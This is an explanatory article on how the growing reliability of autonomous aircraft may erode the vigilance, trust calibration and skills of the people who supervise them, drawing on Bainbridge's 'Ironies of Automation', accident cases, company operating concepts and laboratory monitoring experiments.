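# Complacency and skill decay among supervisors of highly reliable autonomous aircraft

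## Why might a more reliable aircraft have a less capable supervisor?

An autonomous aircraft has software that flies it and handles most faults without commands from a person. A supervisor on the ground watches one or more of these aircraft and can intervene if something goes wrong. The supervisor matters most on the rare flights where the software cannot handle a problem. As the software improves, those flights become rarer, so the supervisor gets less practice at dealing with them, sees fewer events worth watching for, and has more reason to assume that all is well. Greater reliability may therefore leave the supervisor less ready to intervene.

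By 1980, specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were discussing this problem among people who supervised autopilots and industrial plants.

### From flying to supervising

A pilot who flies by hand works in a continuous loop of noticing that the nose has drifted, moving the controls, seeing the result and correcting again. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA report, described a flight as several such loops, one inside another. In the innermost loop, a device called a yaw damper stops the aircraft from swinging from side to side, a motion usually too quick for a person to correct. The next loop is moment-to-moment control of direction, followed by navigation from point to point. The outermost loop consists of a few large decisions, such as which airport to divert to. Automation has spread outwards through these loops. Once autopilots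 could hold a course and flight computers could follow a route, airline pilots began to spend much of a flight choosing settings and checking that the aircraft followed them.

That job is different, but not obviously easier. According to *Human factors of the high technology cockpit*, another NASA study, pilots in automated cockpits did less physical work but a lot of planning, monitoring and weighing of alternatives. The equipment was highly reliable, and many pilots worried about becoming complacent.

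Wiener and Curry predicted that the outermost decisions would always stay with the pilot. They also assumed a crew on board, because they thought an airliner without one would be socially and politically unacceptable for the foreseeable future. Some designers have now dropped that assumption. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-passenger air taxi with no pilot on board. In Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation* (2023), the supervisor can redirect the aircraft to another landing site or order a precautionary landing, but cannot fly it, because the system has no stick or rudder pedals. Each supervisor would oversee several aircraft. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) describes a simulation by Wisk and NASA in which one person supervised three.

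### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants, where control-room operators keep quantities such as temperature and flow near their targets. She used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

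Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that proved too hard to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to suit people's strengths, and Bainbridge called them "an arbitrary collection". The operator has to monitor whether the automation is working and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not.

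Taking over by hand requires a skill that fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a temperature smoothly to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and overcorrects. The difference lies largely in knowing how far to move a control and when, and Bainbridge held that these refinements are especially prone to deteriorate. A once-experienced operator who has since only watched may therefore perform like a beginner. He also finds faults harder to diagnose, because when the temperature swings about, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last adjustment. And he takes over when something has already gone wrong, so he probably needs more skill than routine operation requires.

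Finding the fault depends on knowledge, which people retrieve more easily the more often they use it. Bainbridge compared unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She added that this kind of knowledge develops only when people use it and find out whether what they tried worked, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that those plants depended on skills that later generations would never acquire.

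Even a skilled and knowledgeable person needs to know what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they built up predictions and half-made decisions about what the plant would do next, which they could not have got from a glance at the dials. Someone who has not been controlling the process lacks this picture and, if forced to act quickly, has very little information to act on.

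Bainbridge thought operators could not be relied on to notice trouble. Citing Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore watch instead, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Her half-hour limit may be too simple for aviation. Wiener and Curry had pointed out that vigilance research dealt mostly with simple perception, such as detecting a light, while pilots monitor by reasoning. Their example was a pilot 100 miles from the destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour. The flight needs another 50 gallons, so a gauge reading of 40 is an emergency, even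 though nothing on the panel has flashed. In 1980 they considered it an open question whether this kind of monitoring also gets worse with time on watch.

Finally, the owners installed the automation because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer takes account of more factors, faster and by more exact criteria than a person can, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. When the two disagree, it is hard to see why human judgement should prevail if it was too poor to make the decision. Bainbridge called monitoring under these conditions an "impossible task".

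Her remedies depended on how much time a failure leaves. If the process can keep running for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If there is less time, a person may still manage with responses that need little thought, which take frequent practice on a realistic simulator. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

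She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators of a troublesome plant get plenty of practice responding to alarms, while those at an excellent plant get almost none. However, the excellent plant's good record makes spending on training look least necessary.

### Three claims to test

Applied to autonomous aircraft, Bainbridge's argument implies that supervisors become less practised, less attentive and more trusting as reliability rises. Any of these effects could occur without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

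Supervisors of more reliable aircraft get less practice at intervening. Suppose a supervisor oversees 2,000 flights a year. If one flight in 1,000 needs an intervention, the supervisor intervenes about twice a year. If one in 100,000 does, the supervisor intervenes about once in fifty years, which is longer than a career. Giving each supervisor three aircraft at a time triples the number of flights, but that offsets very little of a hundredfold gain in reliability. These figures don't show how fast the relevant skills fade, or whether simulator sessions can replace the missing experience. Studies of pilots' flying skills and of forgetting are relevant to those questions.

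Attention here means noticing a problem that is visible to the supervisor. Researchers can test it by inserting rare faults into a long watch and recording how many people catch them and how long they take. A fall in detection as the watch goes on would support Bainbridge, while steady detection over several hours, on a task as varied as supervising real flights, would count against her.

Trust concerns what the supervisor chooses to check. A wide-awake person may stop cross-checking a position display because a thousand checks have found nothing. That may be a sensible use of time, and it is worrying only if people check less than the aircraft's real reliability justifies. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which every gain in reliability leaves the operator less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. Wiener and Curry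 had earlier suspected that a middling level of reliability might be the most insidious, because a fairly good machine seems highly reliable but still fails often enough to matter. Operators of a bad machine expect failures and get good at handling them, and operators of a nearly perfect machine seldom have to step in. The two views are compatible, since Endsley was describing the person's readiness and Wiener and Curry the resulting danger, but they suggest different answers about when to worry most.

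### Five terms that are easy to confuse

Complacency means checking automation less than a stated standard requires, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami had the autopilot holding 2,000 feet while they investigated why a landing-gear light had not come on. According to Wiener and Curry, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft sank in a slow spiral into the ground. Nobody on board noticed the loss of height, although an altitude alert had sounded. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as happened on this flight, so the word's suggestion of laziness is often unfair.

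Automation bias means following an automated aid's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Wiener and Curry gave an example of each. The crew of a Texas International DC-9 at Denver felt a false stall warning just as they reached take-off speed. They abandoned the take-off, although airspeed and pitch were normal, and ran off the end of the runway. Wiener and Curry thought the crew had little choice, since a real stall could have been far worse, so following wrong advice can be reasonable. In the second example, a crew in the southern hemisphere typed a northern latitude into their navigation computer. The computer accepted it, and they found the mistake only once they were airborne.

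The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. A pilot on a night crossing might catch a slight drift in fuel flow in the first ten minutes but miss the same drift in the third hour. If the pilot would also have missed it in the first ten minutes, the vigilance decrement doesn't explain the miss.

A person is out of the loop when they do not know what the aircraft is currently doing because they have not been controlling it. Wiener and Curry described a Pan American Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic when its autopilot disengaged. The change was so gentle that the aircraft was in a steep descending spiral before the crew acted, and it lost 30,000 feet before they recovered.

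Skill decay is the loss of a trained ability through lack of use. Airline instructors told Wiener and Curry about copilots who had flown highly automated wide-body jets and then moved to simpler aircraft to become captains. The copilots' flying had noticeably worsened. To remedy this, the instructors had them switch off the automation for a while before the new training began.

Skill decay falls under the claim about practice, the vigilance decrement under the claim about attention, and complacency and automation bias mostly under the claim about trust. Being out of the loop results from how work is divided between the aircraft and the supervisor, so it doesn't fit neatly under any of these claims. It can affect even a supervisor who is recently trained, alert and properly sceptical.

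### How the argument has aged

Barry Strauch assessed Bainbridge's paper in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), after a career at the US National Transportation Safety Board. He found that about 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, more than three times as many as had cited Wiener and Curry, but he was more interested in how well later accidents matched her argument.

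Three landing accidents are his strongest evidence because pilots made the same mistake in all three, over almost thirty years. They left airspeed to the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, and did not keep checking the speed. A DC-10 touched down in New York in 1984 about 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway. A Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam in 2009 slowed from the selected 144 knots to 107 and crashed. A Boeing 777 struck the edge of the runway at San Francisco in 2013, about 20 knots too slow. The autothrottle had malfunctioned in New York and Amsterdam. At San Francisco it worked as designed, but the pilots did not know it had entered a mode in which it no longer controlled speed. Their airline had discouraged even occasional manual flying, contrary to Bainbridge's advice that operators should sometimes take the controls to keep their skills.

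Other cases fit less exactly than they first appear to. Strauch illustrated Bainbridge's warning about oscillation with an accident on a cruise ship. The second mate switched off the automatic steering during an alarming series of turns and made them worse by steering manually. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. But the mate did not know that the captain had entered unsuitable settings before leaving the bridge, and nothing in the account shows that the mate's steering skill had decayed. Strauch also described a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit, and the aircraft went into a steep spiralling dive. Strauch took this as evidence of the strain of watching for hours, but it illustrates at least as well Bainbridge's remark that automatic control can camouflage a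 fault by compensating for it until the situation is beyond control.

Accidents are also a biased sample. Strauch didn't count the crews who caught a faulty autothrottle in time, so his cases show that the failures Bainbridge described happen but give little indication of how often. He acknowledged that flying had become much safer. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. As of 2017, the most recent fatal one involving a commercial jet was the 2013 crash at San Francisco. He credited better procedures, oversight, training and equipment, including automatic warnings of high ground and conflicting traffic.

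People can get worse at intervening while flying gets safer, so this record does not refute Bainbridge. Suppose that faults needing a person become a tenth as common, and the chance of the person mishandling one rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Accidents from this cause still fall by half. Strauch expected Bainbridge's ironies to persist because no developer can credibly promise a system free of unforeseen faults, so regulators and the public will keep demanding that a person be involved.

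### Where an aircraft differs from a plant

Operators can make many plants safe by stopping them, and Bainbridge recommended automating the shutdown where it was simple and cheap. She gave an aircraft in flight as an example of something that must be stabilised instead. The closest equivalent to a shutdown is a landing, which takes time and somewhere to land. Designers of autonomous aircraft are trying to automate that too. Wisk's *How Autonomous Flight Works* describes onboard software that lands the aircraft safely if the link to the ground drops. Lovegren, a Wisk executive, told Aviation Week that the aircraft will also trigger its own landing after a critical failure of propulsion or flight systems, and that expecting a person to step in during an emergency "introduces more risk". This extends the automatic response that Bainbridge recommended for failures lasting a few seconds to emergencies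 that might leave a person more time. The supervisor's slowness matters much less if the software works, but a supervisor whose software misjudges the emergency has only the commands that the designers thought to provide.

The part of her argument about manual skill mostly does not apply to a supervisor with no flight controls, but the rest does. The supervisor still needs both knowledge and a current picture of the situation to choose another landing site or tell an air traffic controller what the aircraft is about to do. These tasks also resemble the leftover tasks her argument begins with.

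Her operators watched one plant, whereas a supervisor may have three aircraft at different stages of flight and need a separate mental picture of each. This could improve or worsen attention. Three aircraft and a busy radio make the work less monotonous, which should help with vigilance, but they also create the competition between tasks in which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency.

The supervisors may also have less skill to begin with. Bainbridge worried about operators losing a skill, but Wisk wants to open the job to people who have never been pilots and so have no flying skill to lose. Without flight controls, these supervisors could also practice only in a simulator. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. She told the story to show how much skill matters to the people who have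 it, but the operators were also getting practice.

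## What will supervisors do in the planned cargo aircraft, air taxis and delivery drones?

One person on the ground may watch a single aircraft or two dozen, depending on the company. Wisk wants each supervisor to oversee up to three air taxis. Reliable Robotics puts a remote pilot in charge of an automated Cessna cargo aeroplane. Elroy Air flew a cargo aircraft with nobody on board over Louisiana in August 2026. At Wing and Zipline, one person already oversees several small delivery drones at once.

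### Who decides and who answers for it

NASA convenes a working group on "m:N" operations, in which a few people (m) share a larger number of aircraft (N). Its members, who come from government, industry and universities, try to identify and reduce the barriers to such flights, according to *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary July 2025* by Emerson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025). Slides presented to the group by Chancey and Politowicz (2024), *NASA Study*, compare the supervisor of an autonomous aircraft to an airliner's "pilot monitoring". While the other pilot flies, the pilot monitoring follows the aircraft's path and energy, points out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The supervisor has the same job while software flies the aircraft.

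The analogy is imperfect because a monitoring pilot has only one aircraft and can take its controls. The slides also distinguish authority from responsibility. As software gains more authority over what the aircraft does, the person still responsible for the flight has to monitor the software, a position much like that of Bainbridge's operators.

Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), written with Wisk, divides authority between the software and the supervisor by task. The software alone keeps the aircraft stable, and nobody on the ground can intervene. In an emergency, the software acts first, but the supervisor can override it while the data link works. On a normal flight, the software follows a fixed route that the supervisor starts and can interrupt. Before take-off, the supervisor accepts legal responsibility for all of these tasks, including stability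 control.

### The five companies

Wisk's supervisors would have no stick, but they could change the aircraft's route, put it in a hold, divert it or order a precautionary landing. They could also enter a heading or an altitude, as an airline pilot does on an autopilot panel, to follow an air traffic controller's instructions. Boeing suggests giving supervisors fewer aircraft while they are doing this. Its maximum is three per supervisor, but the actual number could be one or two, depending on human-factors studies and regulators. A Wisk executive told Aviation Week that the company eventually hopes for five, eight or even ten or more.

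So far, Wisk and NASA have tested one person supervising three aircraft only in simulation. Wisk has been flight-testing two prototypes in 2026, and AIN's *Archer To Acquire Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid from Boeing* (2026) gives 2030 as the latest expected date for passenger service. Archer, a rival air taxi developer, expects to complete the purchase by the end of 2026. Wisk has also opened a test vertiport, a small landing site for air taxis, in Hollister, California. AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) reports that a helicopter with a pilot on board will use it first and that the air taxi's hover tests will come in a later phase.

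Supervisors cannot correct the flight-control software, so they depend on Wisk having verified it properly. A former software engineering manager sued Wisk and Boeing in June 2026, alleging that Wisk fired her after she reported that this software had failed required verification steps. Wisk declined to comment to AIN, citing the pending case.

Reliable Robotics calls the person on the ground a remote pilot, but this pilot does not fly by hand either. In *Flying without a pilot*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the company's chief executive, Robert Rose, says the pilot chooses from "a menu of options", for example to keep clear of other traffic. The screen has no traditional flight-deck controls. The automation covers taxiing, take-off and landing. The company flew a Cessna Caravan with nobody on board in 2023, and AVweb's *Successful Remote-Piloted Flight For Cessna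 Caravan* reports that the remote pilot was 50 miles away. In 2026 the company was still working towards certification of its data link. Reliable Robotics (2026) intends the aircraft to fly in all classes of airspace under instrument flight rules, the rules for flights that navigate by instruments and follow controllers' clearances.

People use the terms for this work loosely. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2026), announced a "remotely piloted" Elroy Air test flight, and in the same announcement Elroy's chief executive called the flights "uncrewed, autonomous". Both descriptions can be true, but neither explains what the person on the ground did. The announcement also omits the number of people per aircraft, the commands available to them and the aircraft's response to a lost link. According to The Next Web's *The FAA just let a pilotless cargo plane fly*, the flights took place at a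 working airport under air traffic control, and over a week the aircraft carried medical supplies, spare parts and water. The flights provided useful experience with the aircraft but little evidence of how well anyone could supervise it.

Small drones have the most aircraft per supervisor so far. Chancey and Politowicz cite a 2021 figure of 24 aircraft to one person for a Zipline operation, and mention early deliveries by Zipline in Ghana and Wing in Australia in which one person supervised several drones. They also list laboratory studies whose estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle range from two aircraft to twelve missiles. That number depends heavily on how automated the vehicles are, so Zipline's figure is no evidence that one person could supervise 24 air taxis.

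In the United States, operators could run even more drones at once under a proposed rule called Part 108. AIN's *Drone Industry Faces Talent Crunch as BVLOS Rules Near Finish Line* describes operators who now run a handful at once under FAA waivers and might one day run 100 or 200. The person in charge, called a flight coordinator in the proposal, would give high-level commands through software rather than control individual drones directly. James McDanolds, who now directs a drone school, once worked on a team with permission to fly up to ten delivery drones at night. He told AIN that the team had to stop thinking like the pilot of one aircraft and start thinking "like air traffic controllers".

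The table compares the jobs. A dash marks a point that the sources leave open.

| | Wisk | Reliable Robotics | Elroy Air | Wing and Zipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft per person | Up to 3 at first | 1 in the 2023 flight | – | Several; 24 in one Zipline operation |
| Commands | Accept the plan; authorise take-off and landing; change route, heading or altitude; hold; divert; land early | Choose from a menu | – | High-level commands, under the proposed US rule |
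| Hand flying | No | No flight-deck controls | – | No direct control, under the proposed US rule |
| Who speaks to air traffic control | Supervisor | Remote pilot | – | – |
| If the data link fails | Aircraft continues on its last clearance and lands itself | – | – | – |
| Flown | Two prototypes, in tests | Test flights, including one with nobody on board | One week of cargo demonstrations | Package deliveries |
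| Simulated | One supervisor with three aircraft | – | – | – |
| Planned | Passenger service by 2030 | Cargo flights in all classes of airspace | Commercial cargo flights from Louisiana | Larger fleets per person, if US rules allow |

### A routine flight

Boeing breaks an air taxi flight into twenty steps. An example trip of 40 nautical miles at 120 knots lasts about twenty minutes. A fleet manager first plans the route, checks the weather and the energy needed, and reserves a landing pad. The supervisor reviews the plan, accepts it and uploads it to the aircraft. Staff at the vertiport board the passengers, check the battery and tow the aircraft to the pad. The supervisor then asks a controller for clearance and sends a signal that allows the aircraft to take off by itself.

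During the cruise the aircraft follows its route, keeps its distance from the traffic ahead and monitors its own battery. Software on the ground compares its progress with the plan and alerts the supervisor if it falls far enough behind to affect other traffic. Boeing assigns this comparison to software partly because "people are poor at simple monitoring functions", as Bainbridge also thought. A synthesised voice may make some of the routine radio calls. Boeing expects controllers to intervene rarely, so on most flights the supervisor only has to watch during the cruise.

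Near the destination, the supervisor confirms that the pad is free and the clearance is still valid, runs a final check and tells the aircraft to land. The aircraft touches down and switches off its motors. The supervisor alerts the ground crew, checks that the aircraft has disarmed itself and helps complete a report. The supervisor's responsibility for the flight ends when the data link is disconnected.

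A supervisor of such flights may be busy for a whole shift. Someone who always had three aircraft in the air on twenty-minute trips would handle nine take-offs and nine landings an hour, which is a take-off or landing about every three minutes. But nearly all of this work is approving things that are already in order. A supervisor who presses "accept" dozens of times a day may take in as little as Bainbridge's operators did when they copied down readings.

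### A flight with a fault

Suppose a battery fault halfway through the trip leaves one aircraft without enough energy to reach its destination safely. Under Boeing's concept, the onboard software detects the shortfall and diverts the aircraft towards an alternative landing site listed in the flight plan. The supervisor gets a notification and can override the diversion. Meanwhile, someone has to coordinate with the controller and the manager of the new landing site, and a hospitality worker in the operations centre talks to the passengers.

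The supervisor's main decision is whether to override the software. Overriding it makes sense if the supervisor has information that the software lacks, for example that a fire has just closed the alternative site. It is much harder to justify if the supervisor merely doubts the battery estimate. They would need to understand the battery well enough to improve on the software's estimate within minutes, perhaps after months in which every estimate was right.

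The other two aircraft still need a supervisor. Boeing proposes handing them to a colleague so that the first supervisor can concentrate on the emergency. A colleague who already had three aircraft would then have five, well over the limit, so the centre would need supervisors with spare capacity. The colleague would also start out of the loop, having followed neither flight.

If the data link fails as well, the supervisor can no longer command the aircraft and can only pass on information. The aircraft tries to reconnect, follows its last clearance and transmits 7400, the code controllers use to identify an aircraft that has lost its link. The supervisor contacts the controller by another route and confirms that the code is showing. Even with a working link, the supervisor cannot change what the aircraft does in the last moments before a possible collision, when it manoeuvres without waiting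 for approval.

### Why the plans differ

Wisk plans to assign fewer people to each passenger aircraft than Reliable Robotics does to each cargo aircraft, so the danger to people on board cannot explain the difference by itself.

Cost is part of the reason for having one person supervise several aircraft. An air taxi with four paying passengers earns little per flight, and a separate remote pilot for each aircraft would restore much of the wage cost that Wisk wants to remove. Wisk's head of system and operations integration told AIN that supervising several flights at once is "paramount" to making the service affordable. A delivery drone carrying one small package earns even less to cover a supervisor's wages.

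Radio work may limit how many aircraft one person can supervise. Aircraft flying under instrument rules near large airports have to deal with controllers, mostly by voice, and one person can follow only so many conversations. *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025) reports that members of NASA's working group discussed this as a potential barrier to routine flights in which one person supervises several aircraft. Boeing accepts that two controllers may call a supervisor at the same moment. It hopes to make this rare through fixed routes and advance agreements, and suggests aids such as a single button that acknowledges an instruction and carries it out. In its 2023 description of the job, Wisk reported testing how supervisors handle instructions from several controllers. Its trials included both pilots and non-pilots, but it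 did not publish the findings.

The companies also differ in their aircraft and in the rules they want to fly under. Reliable Robotics is automating an existing type of aeroplane and wants to use existing airports and procedures, with a pilot responsible for each flight. Wisk has designed a new aircraft without a cockpit, and Boeing acknowledges that current flight rules do not provide for one person supervising several aircraft. Boeing wants new routes and amended rules, and says regulators should allow the arrangement only if it proves at least as safe as flights with a pilot on board.

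The deepest disagreement is over who should choose the landing site in an emergency. Rose wants pilots involved because, he told AOPA, the best place to put an aircraft down is "a very dynamic and a moving target". Boeing's concept lets the software choose the site, using the energy left and its data on possible sites. Rose's argument is strongest where conditions on the ground change in ways that no database records, such as a crowd gathering on an empty field. But even a qualified remote pilot can't avoid the crowd unless the aircraft's cameras show it or a controller reports it.

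Some members of the NASA working group discussed a compromise in which an aircraft can move from a supervisor of several aircraft to a remote pilot responsible for only that one. Lacher says the idea needs more research and does not claim that the group agreed on it. It could ease the shortage of practice, because a remote pilot who took over the difficult flights of ten supervisors would get ten times as much experience of such flights as each supervisor would have had alone. But the pilot would join each flight after the trouble had begun.

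## Do people check automation less as it becomes more reliable?

A supervisor can pass a difficult flight to a remote pilot only after someone notices the difficulty. The aircraft's software should raise most alarms, so the supervisor's monitoring matters mainly for faults the software misses. In laboratory experiments, people overlook many such faults when they have other tasks to do, but very few when monitoring is their only task. They also seem more likely to overlook faults when the automation is more reliable, though the best-known experiment is weaker evidence of this than its reputation suggests.

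### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered by hand, pumped fuel between tanks and monitored engine gauges. Automation normally corrected any gauge pointer that strayed out of range, but sometimes it did nothing and the participant had to step in.

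In one experiment, participants watched gauges for malfunctions that the automation failed to fix, while also doing other tasks. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. For some participants the automation always fixed 14 of them, for others it always fixed nine, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. Participants whose automation alternated caught 82 per cent of its failures, against 33 per cent for those whose automation stayed constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, participants caught nearly every failure, however reliable the automation was.

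The 33 per cent figure covers both people whose automation was constantly good and people whose automation was constantly poor, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The poor automation left seven of 16 malfunctions unfixed, which gave people little reason to relax, yet they missed its failures about as often. The experiment therefore shows that people check automation less when its reliability is constant than when it varies, but not that they check it less when it is more reliable.

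A replication with 24 people came closer to showing that. The people with constantly good automation did worse than every other group, and those with constantly poor automation did about as well as those whose automation varied. The difference between the two experiments is hard to interpret because each group had only six people and the researchers could not obtain some details of the original procedure. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, cite another experiment from 1993, by May and colleagues, in which people also caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the job by hand.

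The replication also tracked participants' eye movements. People with consistently reliable automation left longer gaps between looks at the gauges, and people who left longer gaps caught fewer failures. But the gaps grew only for the first half hour and then shrank towards those of the other groups. If continued reliability had been making these people complacent, the gaps should have kept growing. Their ratings of trust in the automation did not differ significantly from the other groups' ratings, but with so few participants the test could easily have missed a real difference.

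### When failures are rarer

Even the more reliable automation in these experiments failed twice every ten minutes. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once in a session, and about half of the people with several tasks missed the failure.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. As the system became more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it less well. Monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system, which matters for supervisors who may do the job for years. The decline was greatest for displays that took more thought to interpret. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and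 Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) also found that people who said they trusted automation more and used it more often were poorer monitors overall.

The decline with experience appears to conflict with the eye-tracking result, where people's checking partly recovered. This may be because the automation failed at different rates. People who encounter a failure every five minutes are regularly reminded that checking is worthwhile, while those who encounter one in three sessions get almost no reminders. If so, the findings on rare failures are the better guide to how supervisors of highly reliable aircraft will behave.

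An earlier experiment, *Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task With and Without Computer Aiding* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), found that people with an automated aid monitored as well overall as people without one. Participants spent two hours watching simulated air traffic for aircraft on conflicting courses. The aid pointed out conflicts but failed once early in the session and once late. People with the aid reacted more slowly to the first failure but not to the second. Participants had only the traffic to watch, so the result agrees with the near-perfect detection that Parasuraman and colleagues found when people had a single task.

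In all these experiments the automation failed by staying silent. Wrong advice did more damage in a study by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system with an aid that was right on several trials in a row. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. People whose aid disappeared became slower and somewhat less accurate, but those given a wrong diagnosis lost far more accuracy. An aircraft that picks an unsuitable landing site without indicating uncertainty may therefore be harder to supervise than one that alerts its supervisor that it needs help.

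The amount of work the automation does also matters, separately from its reliability. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021), a talk at NASA, describes an experiment in which people moved a robotic arm past hazards to a target. Some steered by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some used an autopilot that followed the line for them. Everything worked for six runs. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. The autopilot users, who had performed best until then, performed worst on that run. People who had only the line got some of the benefit while the system worked and lost little performance when it failed.

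Wickens also presented a 2014 meta-analysis, published with Onnasch, Li and Manzey, of experiments that varied how much of a task was automated. More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed. It was also weakly associated with people knowing less about what was going on, though Wickens cautioned that the correlation might not be causal. Autonomous aircraft are at the most automated end of this scale because they both calculate the route and follow it.

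### Where the attention goes

The usual explanation is that people have limited attention and give it to tasks where neglect has quick, visible effects. The aircraft drifts off target within seconds if a participant stops steering, but usually nothing happens if they stop looking at the gauges. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives this account, in which attention moves from the automated task to the manual ones. It also explains why the problem nearly disappears when participants have no manual task.

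Wickens uses a model called SEEV to predict where people will look. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and in simplified form the probability of looking at a display is

P = salience − effort + expectancy + value.

Salience is how strongly the display catches the eye, and effort is the work of moving one's gaze to it. Expectancy is how often something happens there, and value is the importance of the task it serves. A position display for an aircraft that always keeps to its route has low salience and expectancy. If it is on a separate screen, the effort is high. Only its value gives the supervisor a reason to look. The model predicts that people seldom look at a distant display where little happens, even if they consider it important.

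Eye-tracking studies support part of this account. According to Merritt and colleagues, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But the problem persisted when two teams moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen. A person can have a gauge in plain view while thinking about the steering, so counting glances may overestimate how much some people take in.

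The 2010 review found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment by Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout the period when it was failing. It also reports an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992, taken from the US system for aviation staff to report safety problems. Failure to monitor was the most common error in situation awareness, usually because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation, a separate category, was less common. Pilots may find it easier to admit to being busy than to being too trusting, but the finding agrees with the experiments.

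Other results do not fit so well. Gawron describes a study of 40 students by Prinzel and colleagues (2001). Students whose questionnaire answers suggested that they were prone to complacency were worse at monitoring the automation, as expected, but also worse at steering. If they had moved their attention from the gauges to the steering, they should have steered better. They also scored higher for proneness to boredom, so perhaps they put less effort into the whole exercise.

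Reliable automation might also lead people to miss failures through boredom, because their minds wander when nothing goes wrong. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* describes a test of this idea with 16 volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. The researchers expected more reliable automation to produce more mind wandering, but they found the two to be independent. A study this small could have missed a moderate effect.

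Trust is only loosely related to checking. In slides published by the National Academies, trust is an attitude and dependence is behaviour, and the correlation between them is positive but often low. A supervisor can distrust an aircraft and still have no time to check it. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would monitor various automated systems when busy. Attitudes towards monitoring predicted their answers, but attitudes towards using automation to reduce workload did not. These answers were about imaginary situations, so an operator would learn more about whether supervisors check their aircraft by recording what they look at than by asking about their attitudes.

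### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Even a person who checks on the best possible schedule will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. When a system rarely fails, checking it less may be the right decision.

A simple calculation illustrates the point. Suppose an aircraft fails at random f times an hour, each check costs c in time and attention, and each hour of undetected failure costs C. If the supervisor checks every T hours, the checks cost c/T per hour. A failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so undetected failures cost fCT/2 per hour. The total is

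c/T + fCT/2,

and it is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/(fC)).

Suppose an hour of undetected failure is 20,000 times as bad as the effort of making one check, and the aircraft fails once in 100 hours. The supervisor should then check every six minutes. If failures become a hundred times rarer, the best interval is one hour. The average failure now goes unnoticed for 30 minutes instead of three, so an observer who saw only one such failure would think the supervisor had become careless. Yet the total time spent in undetected failure has fallen by nine-tenths, because failures are so much rarer.

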